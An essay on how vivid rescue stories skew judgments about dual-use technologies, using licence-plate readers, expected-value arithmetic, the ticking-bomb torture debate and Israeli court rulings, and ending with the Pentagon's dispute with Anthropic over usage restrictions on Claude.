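# How rescue stories distort judgments of risk and benefit about dual-use AI systems

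## Rescue stories, dual-use systems and harms that are hard to see

A rescue story is an account, real or imagined, of a system saving a particular person or group, told as a reason to deploy or keep the system. *Police say license plate readers helped them rescue abducted infant* (Phillips, 2026) reports that police in Missouri credited licence-plate readers with the quick recovery of a six-week-old baby. These roadside cameras photograph passing cars and store the plate numbers in a database that police can search. A police chief who repeats the Missouri case to persuade a city council to renew the contract for its own cameras is telling a rescue story.

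People argue from imagined rescues too. The best known is the ticking-bomb scenario, a thought experiment in which torturing a captured bomber is the only way to find a bomb in time. Rescue stories, real or imagined, are appealing because someone was in danger and is now safe. But the council in the example is deciding about every search that officers will run next year, not about the baby, and most of those searches will never become stories.

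### Dual-use systems

A dual-use AI system has a capability that serves both beneficial and harmful purposes. For example, a police officer can use the same license plate search to find a kidnapper's car or an ex-girlfriend's. WTXL's *Kentucky officer accused of using police cameras to track ex* (2026) reports the arrest of an officer who allegedly used plate-reader cameras more than 2,000 times to follow a former partner.

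Narrower senses of the term cause some confusion. *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?* (2026) traces it to the US Office of Technology Assessment, which in the 1990s wanted a word for technologies that underlay weapons of mass destruction but also had peaceful uses. Specialists in arms and export control now commonly apply it to anything with both civilian and military uses. In American AI policy, the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) takes its definition from Executive Order 14110, which reserved the label for large general-purpose models that could do well at seriously dangerous tasks, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons, and so would exclude a plate reader. For rescue stories, the useful definition is the broad one in *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy*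 (2026), which covers technology that can produce substantial social benefit and that people can also use in harmful ways.

TDWI's short primer *The Double-Edged Problem* explains that dual-use AI is awkward because the same model can serve helpful and harmful purposes. Nuclear reactors and nuclear weapons require different engineering, but a language model that explains organic chemistry to a student might, without modification, give somebody else a route to a dangerous compound. Since there is no separate harmful version to ban, a government has to decide who may use the model and for what. It also doesn't help to call a whole field harmful, since even *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (2026), a study of the risks of AI-assisted surveillance, grants that surveillance can serve safety and humanitarian ends.

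Some of the harm comes from honest mistakes rather than harmful purposes. The Institute for Justice, an American civil-liberties law firm, has catalogued more than 100 incidents of plate-reader abuse. *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (Ingraham, 2026) lists wrongful stops and detentions alongside romantic stalking, though an officer who stops the wrong car may have meant well. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's guidance on misuse reasonably excludes accidents, but any assessment of a system's overall effect on people has to include them.

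### Diffuse harm and statistical victims

Diffuse harm is spread over many people, each of whom bears a small loss or a small chance of a large one, so it shows up mainly in statistics. If a town's cameras store a year of every driver's movements, each driver runs a slight risk that someone will misuse the record. Most will never notice anything, but a few may be seriously harmed, for example by a stalker who uses the record to find them.

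Statistical victims are people who will be harmed or saved but whom nobody can yet name, such as the driver whose life a new guardrail will save next winter. *Explaining the "Identifiable Victim Effect"* (Jenni and Loewenstein, 1997) opens with a 1968 passage in which the economist Thomas Schelling contrasts such victims with a single identifiable child. Schelling wrote that if the public heard about a six-year-old girl with brown hair who could live until Christmas if somebody paid for a costly operation, small coins would swamp the post office. If people heard instead that without a sales tax the hospitals of Massachusetts would decay and cause a barely perceptible rise in preventable deaths, few would shed a tear or reach for a chequebook.

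Jenni and Loewenstein describe a continuum between the two sorts of victim rather than a sharp division. It runs from small risks spread over a whole population to certain death for every member of a group. In their example, if 120 people are likely to die in a plane crash this year, we compare those deaths with the millions of people who fly. Once a plane carrying 120 passengers has crashed and killed everyone aboard, we compare the same number of deaths with the 120 people on that plane.

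The benefits and harms of dual-use systems often fall at opposite ends of this continuum. TDWI describes a related imbalance in decisions about access to AI: restrictions burden legitimate users in concrete and immediate ways, while the harms from misuse are "probabilistic and diffuse". According to the primer, this creates a steady pressure towards less restriction, which sometimes leads to the correct answer. That qualification matters because a harm that is hard to see can also be small.

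### Denominators

To judge a system by its successes and failures, we need the denominator, which is the total number of times it was used. Ten rescues would be an astonishing record if the system had run a hundred searches, and a much weaker, though possibly still good, one if it had run a million.

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains why a count of reported AI incidents is hard to interpret. The count can rise because each use has become riskier, because people use the systems more, or because journalists and others report more of what goes wrong. For self-driving cars being tested in California, it is possible to calculate collisions per mile, because state law requires the companies to report collisions and the state also has records of the miles driven. Most AI systems have no such figures, and databases that draw on the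 press contain too many high-profile cases and too few minor ones.

The same gap affects counts of good results. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of failures by AI agents, warns that its counts depend on who publishes, and that people rarely report controls that worked. Likewise, a police force has good reason to publicise the search that found a child, but not the thousands that found nothing.

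Critics of a system need the denominator as much as its defenders do. More than 100 incidents of plate-reader abuse could be alarming or reassuring, depending on how many searches were run and how many abuses went undiscovered. Sometimes the denominator favours the technology. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI, finds that usage is rising substantially faster than incidents, though its incident index is noisy and mixes actual harms with thwarted attempts and lawsuits. The unit of counting also matters. The Kentucky allegations would be one entry in a catalogue of incidents but more than 2,000 in a count of improper searches.

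### An invented camera-search system

Complete numbers are almost never available for real systems, so this example is hypothetical. Police officers use a tool to search the recordings of a large network of street cameras for a number plate or a description. They run a million searches a year. Ten times a year, the police publicly credit the tool with rescuing someone. Every year, 2,000 people also suffer because officers using the tool stop them by mistake or someone with no right to the information learns from it where they have been.

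These numbers are invented. They describe no actual product or police force, and their only merit is that they make the arithmetic easy.

To compare the two sides, one needs the idea of expected value, which is the average result to expect once each outcome has been weighted by its chance. For each kind of outcome, multiply the number of uses by the chance that a use leads to it, and then by how much it matters when it does. Do this for the benefits, do it for the harms, and subtract:

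*Net expected value = (uses × chance of benefit × size of benefit) − (uses × chance of harm × size of harm)*

In the invented system, the chance that a search leads to a credited rescue is 10 in 1,000,000, or 1 in 100,000. If each of the 2,000 harmed people comes from a different search, the chance that a search leads to a harm is 1 in 500. If *B* is the average benefit of a rescue and *H* is the average harm from a wrongful stop or exposure, the net benefit of the million searches is 10*B* − 2,000*H*, which is positive whenever *B* is more than 200 times *H*.

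So the judgment depends on whether one rescue outweighs 200 wrongful stops or exposures. If the rescues save children's lives and the typical stop delays a motorist by ten minutes, many people would say it easily does. If some of the stops happen at gunpoint, or some of the exposures lead a violent man to a woman who had moved away from him, *H* goes up and the answer is less clear. Someone who hears "ten against 2,000" and immediately concludes that the tool is bad has left out a term in the comparison, as has someone who hears only about the ten.

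The example also leaves out some benefits and harms. A real tool of this kind would find stolen cars and burglars too, and it might make ordinary people uneasy about where they drive. A full comparison of benefits and harms would need to count each of these effects separately.

### Would it have happened anyway?

*B* should include only added rescues, meaning those that would not have happened without the system. So far the sum has included every credited rescue, meaning any that somebody publicly attributes to the system, even if it would have happened anyway.

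A case from Alabama shows how hard it can be to tell how much a system contributed to a rescue. Blevins (2026), in *Moody Police say Flock cameras helped locate missing 13-year-old, arrest suspect*, describes how police in the town of Moody searched for a missing girl. They identified a vehicle using Flock plate readers and surveillance footage from nearby businesses, and officers in another city found the girl in it, unharmed. The police did not credit the Flock cameras alone, and it is unclear from the account whether the footage from the businesses would have been enough. London's Metropolitan Police write that facial recognition lets officers catch offenders whose breaches "otherwise may have gone unnoticed". This is at least the right kind of claim, because it concerns what would have happened without the technology, but the word "may" leaves open how much the technology added.

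Harms need the same correction. In AI policy this is called marginal risk, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as the extent to which releasing a model counterfactually increases risk beyond what existing models or other technologies already pose. Marginal risk matters, according to the U.S. AI Safety Institute, because bad actors may already have tools that serve them better than the new model would. For example, a jealous officer without a camera network could still watch someone's house from a parked car.

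Suppose, in the invented system, that ordinary police work would have saved six of the ten rescued people, and that officers working from radio descriptions would have wrongly stopped 500 of the 2,000 anyway. The sum becomes 4*B* − 1,500*H*, and a rescue now has to outweigh 375 harms instead of 200. The threshold would be 500 if only the rescues were corrected and 150 if only the harms were. An advocate who considers what would have happened anyway for one but forgets to do so for the other can therefore move the threshold a long way without saying anything false.

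### Three questions that one story can merge

Someone who hears about the girl in Moody may come to view the cameras favourably, and that view can combine answers to three separate questions.

- Was this use right?
- Does the system do more good than harm?
- Is a general permission to use it wise?

The search itself is hard to object to, since a child was missing and the police were looking for the car. But judging whether plate readers do more good than harm means weighing all their benefits and harms, and this case adds at most one rescue. Whether it is wise to allow such searches in general depends on rules about who may search, for what reason, with whose approval, and how long the data stay in the database. The story appeared during a debate in Alabama about such rules. Blevins links it to proposals for warrants, shorter data retention and tougher penalties for misuse, and to the case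 of a sheriff who fired a deputy for misusing the cameras.

Whether an officer acts wrongly in using a tool is a separate question from whether the city should have bought it. An officer who searches for a missing child does nothing wrong, even if the city should never have bought the tool, while a tool that may be excellent on balance can still be used to stalk a former partner. Firing the stalker addresses that officer's conduct but leaves the system unchanged, which is why Fradella (2026), in *The Trouble with Flock Cameras is the Surveillance System's Architecture*, locates the problem in how the system is built and not just in some of its users.

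The last two questions are the easiest to confuse. Suppose, using the original invented figures of ten rescues and 2,000 harms, that requiring a warrant would lose one rescue because the judge took too long, but would prevent 1,500 harms. The total would then be 9*B* − 500*H*, which is better than the unrestricted 10*B* − 2,000*H* unless a single rescue outweighs 1,500 wrongful stops or exposures. So if someone thinks a rescue is worth 400 of these harms, the unrestricted tool does more good than harm, but the unrestricted permission is still a mistake because the warrant rule does better. The alternative to a general permission is often a narrower one, which rescue stories seldom include.

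### The claim to be tested

The claim is that rare, vivid benefits get more weight in decisions about dual-use systems than their numbers support. In the example, a council member might say, on reflection, that a rescue is worth 100 wrongful stops or exposures, accept all the invented figures, and still vote for the tool because of a story about one child, even though the tool does more harm than good by that member's own values.

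This could be wrong in two ways. First, the effect may be small. Psychologists have reported an identifiable-victim effect, a tendency to do more for a specific person than for equally needy people known only as numbers, but it might be weak or vanish when people have figures in front of them and a real budget to spend. Experiments and records of actual decisions can test this.

Alternatively, the extra weight may be deserved, and no experiment on how people choose could rule that out. Jenni and Loewenstein found scholars divided, with some deploring the preference for identified victims as irrational and others praising it as humanizing. Schelling, who helped make the contrast famous, did not think it a simple error. According to a summary of his view reproduced on the economics website Econlib, communities will spend millions to save someone trapped in a mine but refuse $200,000 for a guardrail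 that would save an average of one life a year. The summary says this is not economically irrational, because abandoning a known victim in distress differs from running a small risk on the road. If that is right, a council member who gives the child extra weight has not necessarily miscounted. The rescue would have value beyond the number of lives saved, and *B* would be larger than it looked.

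## The ticking-bomb argument and what it takes for granted

The best-studied argument from an imagined rescue is about torture. McMahan's *Torture and Method in Moral Philosophy* quotes an early version from a 1973 article by the political philosopher Michael Walzer. Bombs in apartment buildings around a city will go off within 24 hours, and a political leader holds a captured rebel who "knows or probably knows" where they are. The leader orders the man's torture despite believing that torture is always wrong. Walzer was mainly exploring how politics can force leaders to break ordinary moral rules. Later writers simplified the case by replacing the smaller bombs with one nuclear bomb and the rebel with a terrorist. They also dropped the "probably" and made torture the only hope of finding the bomb in time.

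### Admitting one exception

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the scenario appeared regularly in American newspapers. Dershowitz (2001), a Harvard law professor, asked in *Is There a Torturous Road to Justice?* whether torturing one guilty terrorist to save a thousand civilians would shock the conscience of all decent people. He argued that it would not, using the smaller case of a kidnapper who has buried a child in a box with two hours of oxygen and refuses to say where. In a later interview, quoted in Opinio Juris' *Dershowitz and the “Ticking Time-Bomb” Fantasy* (2008), he said that everyone would torture if they knew it could save such a child, and would be right to do so.

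In *The Truth about Torture* (2005), the columnist Charles Krauthammer imagines that a terrorist has planted a nuclear bomb in New York that will kill a million people in an hour. The police have him, he knows where the bomb is, and he won't talk. Krauthammer thinks that anyone with "the slightest belief" that hanging the man by his thumbs would save the city has a duty to do it. He was arguing against Senator John McCain's bill to ban cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment of prisoners. He argues that even if the case never occurs, it establishes that torture is not always wrong, which leaves only the question of when it is justified.

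People who accept the scenario can disagree about what it justifies. Scheppele, in *Hypothetical Torture in the “War on Terrorism”*, notes that the political theorist Jean Bethke Elshtain also used a variant. But Elshtain called Dershowitz's main proposal, that judges should issue "torture warrants" in such cases, a "stunningly bad idea". Steinhoff (2006) quotes her verdict with approval in *Torture*.

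In *Liberalism, Torture, and the Ticking Bomb*, Luban (2005) identifies the same step as Krauthammer but treats it as a trick. The scenario is aimed at someone who believes that torture is always wrong. Once she grants a single exception, she can no longer say that her opposition rests on principle, and her opponent no longer carries the burden of proof. Luban compares her to a vegetarian persuaded to eat one oyster because it has no nervous system. The scenario also makes the torturer look like a firefighter doing something desperate for other people's sake. Scheppele describes the result as a wedge that moves the argument from whether to torture to how serious the consequences must be.

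Krauthammer's own essay shows how quickly the threshold for justifying torture can fall. It opens with a million lives at stake and an hour to go. By the end, he has endorsed torture to find a single kidnapped soldier and proposed a second exception for senior terrorists whose information has a "slower fuse". In Krauthammer (2009), *Pelosi was silent on torture*, the ticking-bomb case requires only one innocent life at stake. In the same column, in a passage quoted in The New Republic's *Daily Affirmation 5/1*, he concedes that in the second exception "we know less" about the fuse and the next attack. These positions are consistent, since Krauthammer may always have thought one life enough and started with a million because the answer was clearest there. But a reader who accepts torture to save a million people has not thereby accepted it in the other cases.

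Accepting one exception to a rule does not reduce the rule to a question of how much benefit justifies breaking it. Most people think it is sometimes right to kill, for example in self-defence, but they do not see the law of murder that way. They can still ask who may decide, on what evidence, and whether a written exception would do more harm than good.

### Seven things the reader grants

A reader who answers yes has accepted more than a bomb. Allhoff (2005), in *A Defense of Torture*, sets most of it out openly. The police are certain that the captive is responsible, that he knows how to defuse the bomb, that he won't tell them without torture, that under torture he will tell them exactly what they need and nothing false, and that no other method would work. Luban adds assumptions about the people doing the torturing. Together with the deadline, this makes seven conditions:

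1. There really is a planned attack, and officials know it.
2. The attack is imminent.
3. The captive is the right person and has the information.
4. Torture will get the truth out of him in time to stop the attack.
5. Nothing else would work.
6. The officials are acting only to save lives.
7. The torture is an isolated act.

Small changes to these conditions, such as a longer deadline, make a large difference. Human Rights Watch asks why, if torture is acceptable to prevent an attack in the next hour, it should not be acceptable to prevent one tomorrow, next week or next year. Luban points out that interrogators of al-Qaeda suspects wanted any information that might help to dismantle the organisation, and were almost never looking for a bomb about to explode. He argues that if al-Qaeda itself counts as the ticking bomb, then Japan would have been justified in torturing American prisoners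 in the Second World War on the chance of learning how to shoot down the Enola Gay, the aircraft that dropped the atomic bomb on Hiroshima.

Relaxing the third condition is just as damaging. Luban imagines that one of fifty captives at Guantánamo might know where Osama bin Laden is hiding, but nobody knows which one. To be sure of torturing the right captive, interrogators would also have to torture 49 people with nothing to tell. Even finding bin Laden might not save a life, since the American government was then playing down the importance of catching him.

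The philosopher Henry Shue calls this kind of improvement idealisation, which means giving an example favourable features that reality lacks. Three of his examples come from the ticking-bomb story. The first is the right man: officials in the story hold the person who planted the bomb, whereas real officials often hold someone who may have known him. The second is prompt and accurate disclosure. The captive in the story talks quickly and truthfully, but a real one might hold out until the deadline or send the police to the wrong district. The third is the rare, isolated case, in which officials torture once, for an excellent reason, and then stop. Shue's companion term, abstraction, means leaving out unfavourable features, such as the organisation that would have to train the torturers.

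### How the conditions multiply

Each condition can seem fairly safe to assume on its own. But the scenario requires all seven to hold at once, which can be much less likely than any one of them holding.

Suppose that each of the seven assumptions has an 80% chance of being true, and that they are independent, meaning that learning whether one is true doesn't change the odds of the others. The chance that all seven are true is then 0.8 to the seventh power, or about 21%. An official who was 80% sure of each assumption might feel confident in the argument, yet at least one assumption would be false almost four times in five. The chance that all seven are true rises to about 70% if each is 95% likely, and falls below 1% if each is 50% likely.

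In real cases, the conditions are not independent. A reliable informer inside the plot would make it more likely both that the bomb exists and that the police have the right man. A very short deadline makes it more likely that nothing else would work, but less likely that torture will work in time. If each of the seven conditions has an 80% chance of holding, the chance that all seven hold could be anything from zero to 80%, depending on how they are linked. The 21% figure therefore illustrates how doubts accumulate and is not an estimate for actual interrogations. A better method is to estimate the chance that there is a bomb, then the chance that this man planted it *if* there is one, and so on through the conditions, and to multiply the results.

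Unlike the other conditions, those about motive and isolation affect whether we should trust the officials with the decision, not whether the bomb gets found. A sadist could find the bomb, and so could an official who tortures people every week. Without these two, five conditions remain. If they are independent and each has an 80% chance of holding, all five hold about 33% of the time.

Allhoff has a good reply to anyone who thinks that such arithmetic settles the matter. His conditions are meant to be sufficient for torture to be permissible, not necessary, so if one fails, torture may or may not be permissible. The chance that torture is permissible could therefore be higher than the 21% chance that all the conditions hold. But a defender would need a further argument to justify torture in an imperfect case, because the reader agreed to it only in the perfect one.

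### A 1% chance of saving a thousand lives

Another argument uses expected value. If a million lives are at stake, even a small chance of saving them seems worth a great deal, which may be why Krauthammer required only the slightest belief that torture would work.

Luban tests this reasoning with smaller numbers. A 1% chance of saving a thousand lives is worth ten lives on average. He asks whether officials may therefore torture up to nine people for that chance. They may if only the totals matter and torturing someone is no worse than letting someone die.

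If officials made the same decision 100 times, with nine new captives each time, they would torture 900 people. On average they would succeed once and save a thousand lives, while in the other 99 attempts they would torture 891 people and save nobody. The lives saved would still outnumber the people tortured, so the calculation favours torture, and Luban expects readers to be appalled by that. He adds that if the captives will not talk, the same reasoning could support torturing a suspect's child in front of him, since the child is no more innocent than the 49 captives who knew nothing.

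The calculation is also sensitive to the estimated chance of success. If that chance is 0.1% instead of 1%, the expected benefit falls from ten lives to one, and torturing even two people fails the test. Officials in an emergency would have no record of similar cases to help them tell 1% from 0.1%, so the number of people they could torture would depend on a guess.

Luban argues that the real choice is between certain anguish and the mere possibility of learning something vital. This is a strong reply to people who would decide only by adding up harms and benefits, but it is much weaker against those who think that the bomber, unlike the 49 innocent captives, has lost his right not to suffer.

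### The case for the scenario

Some critics object to imaginary cases altogether. McMahan, a moral philosopher, answers that these cases let us examine one consideration at a time. To find out whether intentions matter morally, we can imagine two people who act identically and with the same results, except that one intends a harm and the other only foresees it. Two historical events would differ in many other ways that distract from the question. McMahan thinks the ticking bomb is the same kind of case as philosophers' other examples, and more realistic than most.

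This is consistent with Shue's complaint, because whether a detail matters depends on the question. Doubts about the captive's identity are a distraction when we ask whether torture could ever be right, so it makes sense to remove them. But those doubts are a large part of what we should discuss when deciding whether to give interrogators the authority to torture.

Allhoff uses the case to test moral theories. He argues that utilitarianism, virtue ethics, most theories based on rights or agreements, and several others could all permit torture under his conditions, so we needn't decide which of them is correct. The main exception is Immanuel Kant's ethics, which forbids treating a person merely as a means. Allhoff concludes that Kant's theory is mistaken, because it implies that torture is wrong even in the ticking-bomb case, and he holds that it isn't. His argument doesn't depend on the case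 being likely. Philosophers reject simple utilitarianism because it could require a surgeon to kill one healthy person for organs that would save five others, even though that case is hypothetical too.

The logic is valid, but the conclusion depends on the judgment that torture would be permissible. Allhoff calls this self-evident and admits that his arguments will not work on people who disagree. Ben Juratowitch is one of those people. He argues that torture would be wrong even if a ticking-bomb situation did occur, and Mayerfeld, in *The Absolute Prohibition of Torture*, finds considerable force in his argument.

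McMahan shares Allhoff's judgment about the case but thinks most people misunderstand why torture would be permissible, because the thousands of potential victims make it look like a matter of numbers. He therefore changes the example so that the captured terrorist has ordered his followers to torture one innocent person at a secret location. Torturing the terrorist would reveal the location and stop them, though he would have to suffer more than their victim otherwise would. McMahan thinks this could still be permissible. If so, the justification must be that the terrorist is liable, not that torturing him reduces total suffering. This means that by culpably making it unavoidable that someone will suffer, he has lost his right not to be the one who does.

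Steinhoff applies similar reasoning to individual acts, using an example from the film *Dirty Harry*. A kidnapper has hidden a girl who will suffocate, and a detective stands on his wounded leg until the kidnapper says where she is. Steinhoff thinks the detective is morally justified, not merely excusable, because the kidnapper created a situation in which either he or the girl must suffer. In Steinhoff's retelling the girl is saved, but in the film the police find her dead. The discrepancy shows how easily a remembered story can gain a successful ending, though it does not refute the argument, since the detective acted on what he knew at the time.

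Steinhoff also answers the objection that torture is unreliable. He imagines a man under fire whose only weapon has a one-in-a-million chance of disabling his attacker in time. If it fails, it still causes the attacker terrible pain, but too late to save the victim. Steinhoff cannot see why the victim should give up even this tiny chance for the attacker's benefit. That seems right, but the victim can see who is shooting at him. If one of Luban's fifty captives has the information and nobody knows which, each captive has only a 2% chance of being the one who could end the danger.

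Steinhoff answers the worry about torturing the wrong person by arguing that we accept similar risks elsewhere. Courts sometimes punish innocent people, and a bodyguard may shoot someone whose gun turns out to be a toy. McMahan likewise says that uncertainty affects every kind of defensive harm, although the risk is generally much greater with torture. So doubt alone does not rule torture out, but its defender must say how much doubt is acceptable, which the original scenario did not require. Steinhoff goes further and suggests that members of a terrorist group might be liable to torture even if they don't know where the bomb is. If so, the argument no longer requires a captive who has information, and it covers many more people than the bomber whose case first made it persuasive.

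The legal scholar Oren Gross maintains that catastrophic cases are rare but real, which is a reason to think about them in advance. McMahan agrees that it would be irresponsible not to, since a soldier or an agent might one day face such a choice. In Times Higher Education's *When torture is the least evil of terrible options*, Dershowitz says that the truly extraordinary situation he has in mind has not yet arisen, to his knowledge, and may never arise.

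### From one case to a policy

Anyone who judges, as most people do, that torture would be permissible in the ticking-bomb scenario has a good reason to reject the claim that torture would be morally wrong in every conceivable case. But the scenario doesn't establish what a government should permit.

Several of its defenders say this themselves. Allhoff writes that the judgment alone would not justify the harsh interrogation methods in use at Guantánamo, though he suspects that torture is sometimes justified in the real world. Steinhoff defends the detective but opposes torture warrants, which would give torturers the state's backing. McMahan wants the law to forbid all torture without consent, because deterring the torture of innocent people matters far more than legally permitting the very rare justified cases. He thinks a justified torturer should hope, at best, for an excuse or a lenient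 sentence. Crooked Timber's *The ticking bomb problem* (2004) argues similarly that an official who tortures in response to a proven, immediate danger and then confesses voluntarily might plead for a lighter sentence, but should still lose the job and spend some time in prison.

Dershowitz wants a policy, but the scenario alone does not support it. In *Tortured Reasoning* (2004), he writes that he opposes torture in principle, that governments already practise it in secret, and that requiring a warrant would make it rarer and more accountable. The last two are claims about how institutions behave, and an imagined bomb is not evidence for them. According to Mayerfeld, the scenario also tends to suggest, without support, that such situations are a realistic possibility and that governments could limit torture to them.

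A policy applies to every case that officials *believe* is a ticking bomb. Suppose the officials described earlier, who are 80% sure of each of seven independent conditions, use their authority 100 times. Only about 21 of those cases would match the scenario that readers approved. The other 79 would each lack at least one condition, and the officials could not tell at the time which ones. Torture might be defensible in some of the 79, but the scenario gives no reason to think so.

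### Questions for a rescue story about a technology

The seven conditions suggest questions to ask when someone tells a rescue story to support a camera network or another dual-use system.

| What the ticking bomb takes for granted | What to ask about the technology |
|---|---|
| The attack is real | Was the person really in danger? |
| It is imminent | Would waiting for approval have cost a life? |
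| The captive is the right person | How often does the system pick out the wrong person? |
| Torture works in time | In what share of searches does the system help? |
| Nothing else would work | Would ordinary methods have succeeded anyway? |
| Officials only want to save lives | Who else could use it, and for what? |
| It happens once | How often will people use it after they get it? |

In the story of the missing girl in Moody, Alabama, the danger is easy to accept, but the police might have found her without the plate readers. One case also can't show how often the cameras lead officers to the wrong car, or what other searches officers will run. A true story can still be idealised if the teller lets listeners assume favourable answers to the questions it leaves open.

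The comparison with torture is flawed because most uses of dual-use AI are not wrong in themselves. Torture is a grave wrong in almost every case, so accepting even one exception is a significant concession. Hardly anyone thinks it is always wrong to look up a number plate. A council member who agrees that the police in Moody were right to search for the girl has given up no principle, and she has no reason to feel that the only question left is how much use to allow.

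Low odds also matter less for a camera search than for torture. A 1% chance of finding a missing child would be an excellent reason to search a database for one car, because an unsuccessful search may harm nobody, whereas torture harms someone even when it fails. The seven conditions are more useful for deciding whether to buy the system and what rules to put around it, and it would be a mistake to require an officer to meet all of them before running a search.

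In another respect, though, the technology is harder to defend than the torture in the story. McMahan and Steinhoff justify harming the bomber on the grounds that he is responsible for the danger. Most of the drivers whose movements a camera network records have done nothing wrong, and neither has the motorist whom officers stop by mistake. McMahan allows that harming innocent people can sometimes be the lesser evil, but only if it prevents substantially greater harm. The justification for a camera network therefore depends largely on how many people it harms and how severely.

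## How one emergency becomes a standing permission

The interrogator in the ticking-bomb story knows how to make a captive talk, but the story leaves out the organisation that trained him. Shue calls this kind of omission abstraction, and it is harder to notice than idealisation. A reader may well question whether the captive's guilt could be certain, but is unlikely to think of a training school that the story never mentions.

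The omission matters because no government can set up an organisation like this that exists only during an emergency. It has to hire, train and authorise people beforehand, and they keep their skills and authority afterwards. They then have a standing permission, which is a general authority to use a method or system rather than permission to use it in one emergency.

### The organisation behind the interrogator

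In a 2004 paper, the psychologist Jean Maria Arrigo listed what a government would need if it wanted to use torture to stop ticking bombs. Well-trained torturers, and doctors to assist them, would have to be available at short notice in all the major locations. Scientists would have to research new techniques in secret, since terrorist groups would prepare their members for the old ones. Courts would have to give permission in advance because there would be no time for a hearing, and the programme would turn away independent monitors for security reasons. Arrigo argued from costs and benefits, not rights, because she wanted to reach officials who think that way. She concluded that the programme would fail against terrorism and would damage medicine, science, the police, the courts and the armed forces.

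Most of the list follows from the story's conditions. If the captive must talk within an hour, his interrogator needs skills that take training. If there is no time to ask a judge, somebody must have given permission already. A defender of the scenario could remove the organisation by imagining an untrained officer who improvises, but then the torture is much less likely to work in time.

In 1978 Shue wrote that he could see no way to deny that torture would be permissible in a case exactly like the ticking bomb. He still wanted torture to stay illegal, so that an official who thought it the lesser evil would have to justify it in court. Almost thirty years later he withdrew that allowance. He concluded that we can imagine rare torture but cannot institutionalise it, because a government that keeps competent torturers ready will not use them only rarely, and one that doesn't will have nobody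 competent when the exceptional case arrives.

This is too strong as a general rule about institutions. Crews have stood ready to launch nuclear missiles for decades without launching one at an enemy. But nobody can hide a nuclear launch, and nobody is tempted to order one for a minor crime. Torture happens in a closed room, and an interrogator can always think of another question worth asking. So a method's use seems most likely to spread when people can repeat it easily, conceal it and apply it to lesser problems. Searching a camera database meets all three conditions, although each search does far less harm than torture.

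Israel once had an organisation rather like the one on Arrigo's list. The Supreme Court of Israel described it in *Public Committee Against Torture v. Israel* (1999), a case about the General Security Service, which investigates suspected terrorists. Its interrogators shook suspects violently. They also tied them in a contorted position on a low, tilted chair, with a sack over the head and loud music playing. They worked under written directives and needed permission from senior officers. A committee of ministers had approved the rules, and the state said that doctors were present wherever interrogations took place. The state also said that interrogators shook suspects only in very specific cases and as a last resort, and that doing so had prevented murderous attacks. One man had died after they shook him. When petitioners complained that the sacks were suffocating, the state promised to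 try to find a ventilated kind, which suggests that using them had become routine rather than something improvised in an emergency.

### Warrants, disobedience and necessity

Suppose a government accepts that torture could be right in some very rare case. Lawyers have proposed several ways to allow for that case, and these proposals would probably lead to very different amounts of torture.

Dershowitz's torture warrants would require officials to show a judge their evidence, which should stop some of the weakest cases. But warrants would also make torture available to officials who would never have broken the law to use it. Suppose that officials secretly torture 20 people a year, that a warrant system would stop half of this, and that judges would grant half of any new applications from law-abiding officials. Torture would become rarer only if there were fewer than 20 new applications a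 year. With 40, the total would rise from 20 to 30. Dershowitz may be right that warrants would reduce the total, but nobody has the numbers needed to tell.

The legal scholar Oren Gross would keep the ban on torture absolute and rely on what he calls official disobedience. An official who believed that only torture could prevent a catastrophe would have to break the law, admit it openly and wait for the public's judgment. The public could ratify the act, for example through a jury's acquittal or a presidential pardon, or let the official go to prison. This should keep torture rare, since only someone very sure of the emergency would take the risk. But ratification can become a habit. If a frightened public forgives the first five torturers, the sixth has much less to fear. The design also relies on officials to confess to something they could easily hide.

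The Israeli judges considered a third possibility, the defence of necessity, which frees a person from criminal liability for an act that was immediately necessary to save someone from serious harm when there was no alternative. The state argued that if this defence would excuse an interrogator afterwards in a ticking-bomb case, his superiors could tell him beforehand when to use force.

The court rejected that step. Its president, Aharon Barak, was prepared to assume that necessity could excuse an interrogator in a ticking-bomb case, even if the bomb would not go off for days or weeks. But he described necessity as an improvised reaction to an unpredictable event, so it could not support permanent directives on interrogation. An interrogator who used force would exceed his authority and find out later whether he had a defence.

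The judges knew of a rescue story when they reached this conclusion. One petitioner had been involved in bombing a Tel Aviv café, an attack that killed three women. After his cell was arrested and interrogated, a second, identical bomb was found in his village. The security service also said that he had revealed other crucial information only because of his interrogation. Barak recounted this without disputing it and still found the methods unlawful.

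The ruling ended the authority for routine use, but it left two ways for use of these methods to rise again. Parliament could authorise them by statute, or the attorney general could issue guidelines on when interrogators who pleaded necessity would not be tried. An interrogator who can predict that he won't be tried has something close to permission. Justice Yaakov Kedmi agreed that the directives were illegal but could not accept leaving the state helpless in a ticking-bomb case. He proposed suspending the judgment for a year, during which the attorney general could approve exceptional methods in such cases. This resembles a warrant system with the attorney general in place of the judge, and none of his eight colleagues adopted it.

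In *Tbeish v. Attorney General* (2018), the Supreme Court of Israel considered a petition from a man who said that interrogators from the same service, by then renamed, had tortured him. One petition cannot show how often interrogators used force after 1999. But unless interrogators believe that somebody might prosecute them, a defence that applies only after the fact will not limit how often they use force.

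### From a locked phone to a missile

People also go from one emergency to a general permission when they argue about technology. In 2014 James Comey, then director of the FBI, objected to phones that police could not open even with a court order in a child kidnapping case. Almost anyone would want the police to open the kidnapper's phone. But a manufacturer's method for opening it would also open every other phone of the same design, and the example leaves out the criminals or foreign spies who might find that method too.

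In the best-known of these disputes, the FBI tried to force Apple to unlock an iPhone belonging to suspects in the San Bernardino terrorist attack. Apple refused, and the FBI got in without Apple's help by using existing bugs in the company's code (Albergotti, 2026, *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*).

Albergotti makes the comparison while reporting on a dispute about Claude, a family of AI language models made by Anthropic. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which the government now calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow the military and its contractors "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of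 them but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, which broadly means letting machines choose and attack targets without a human decision.

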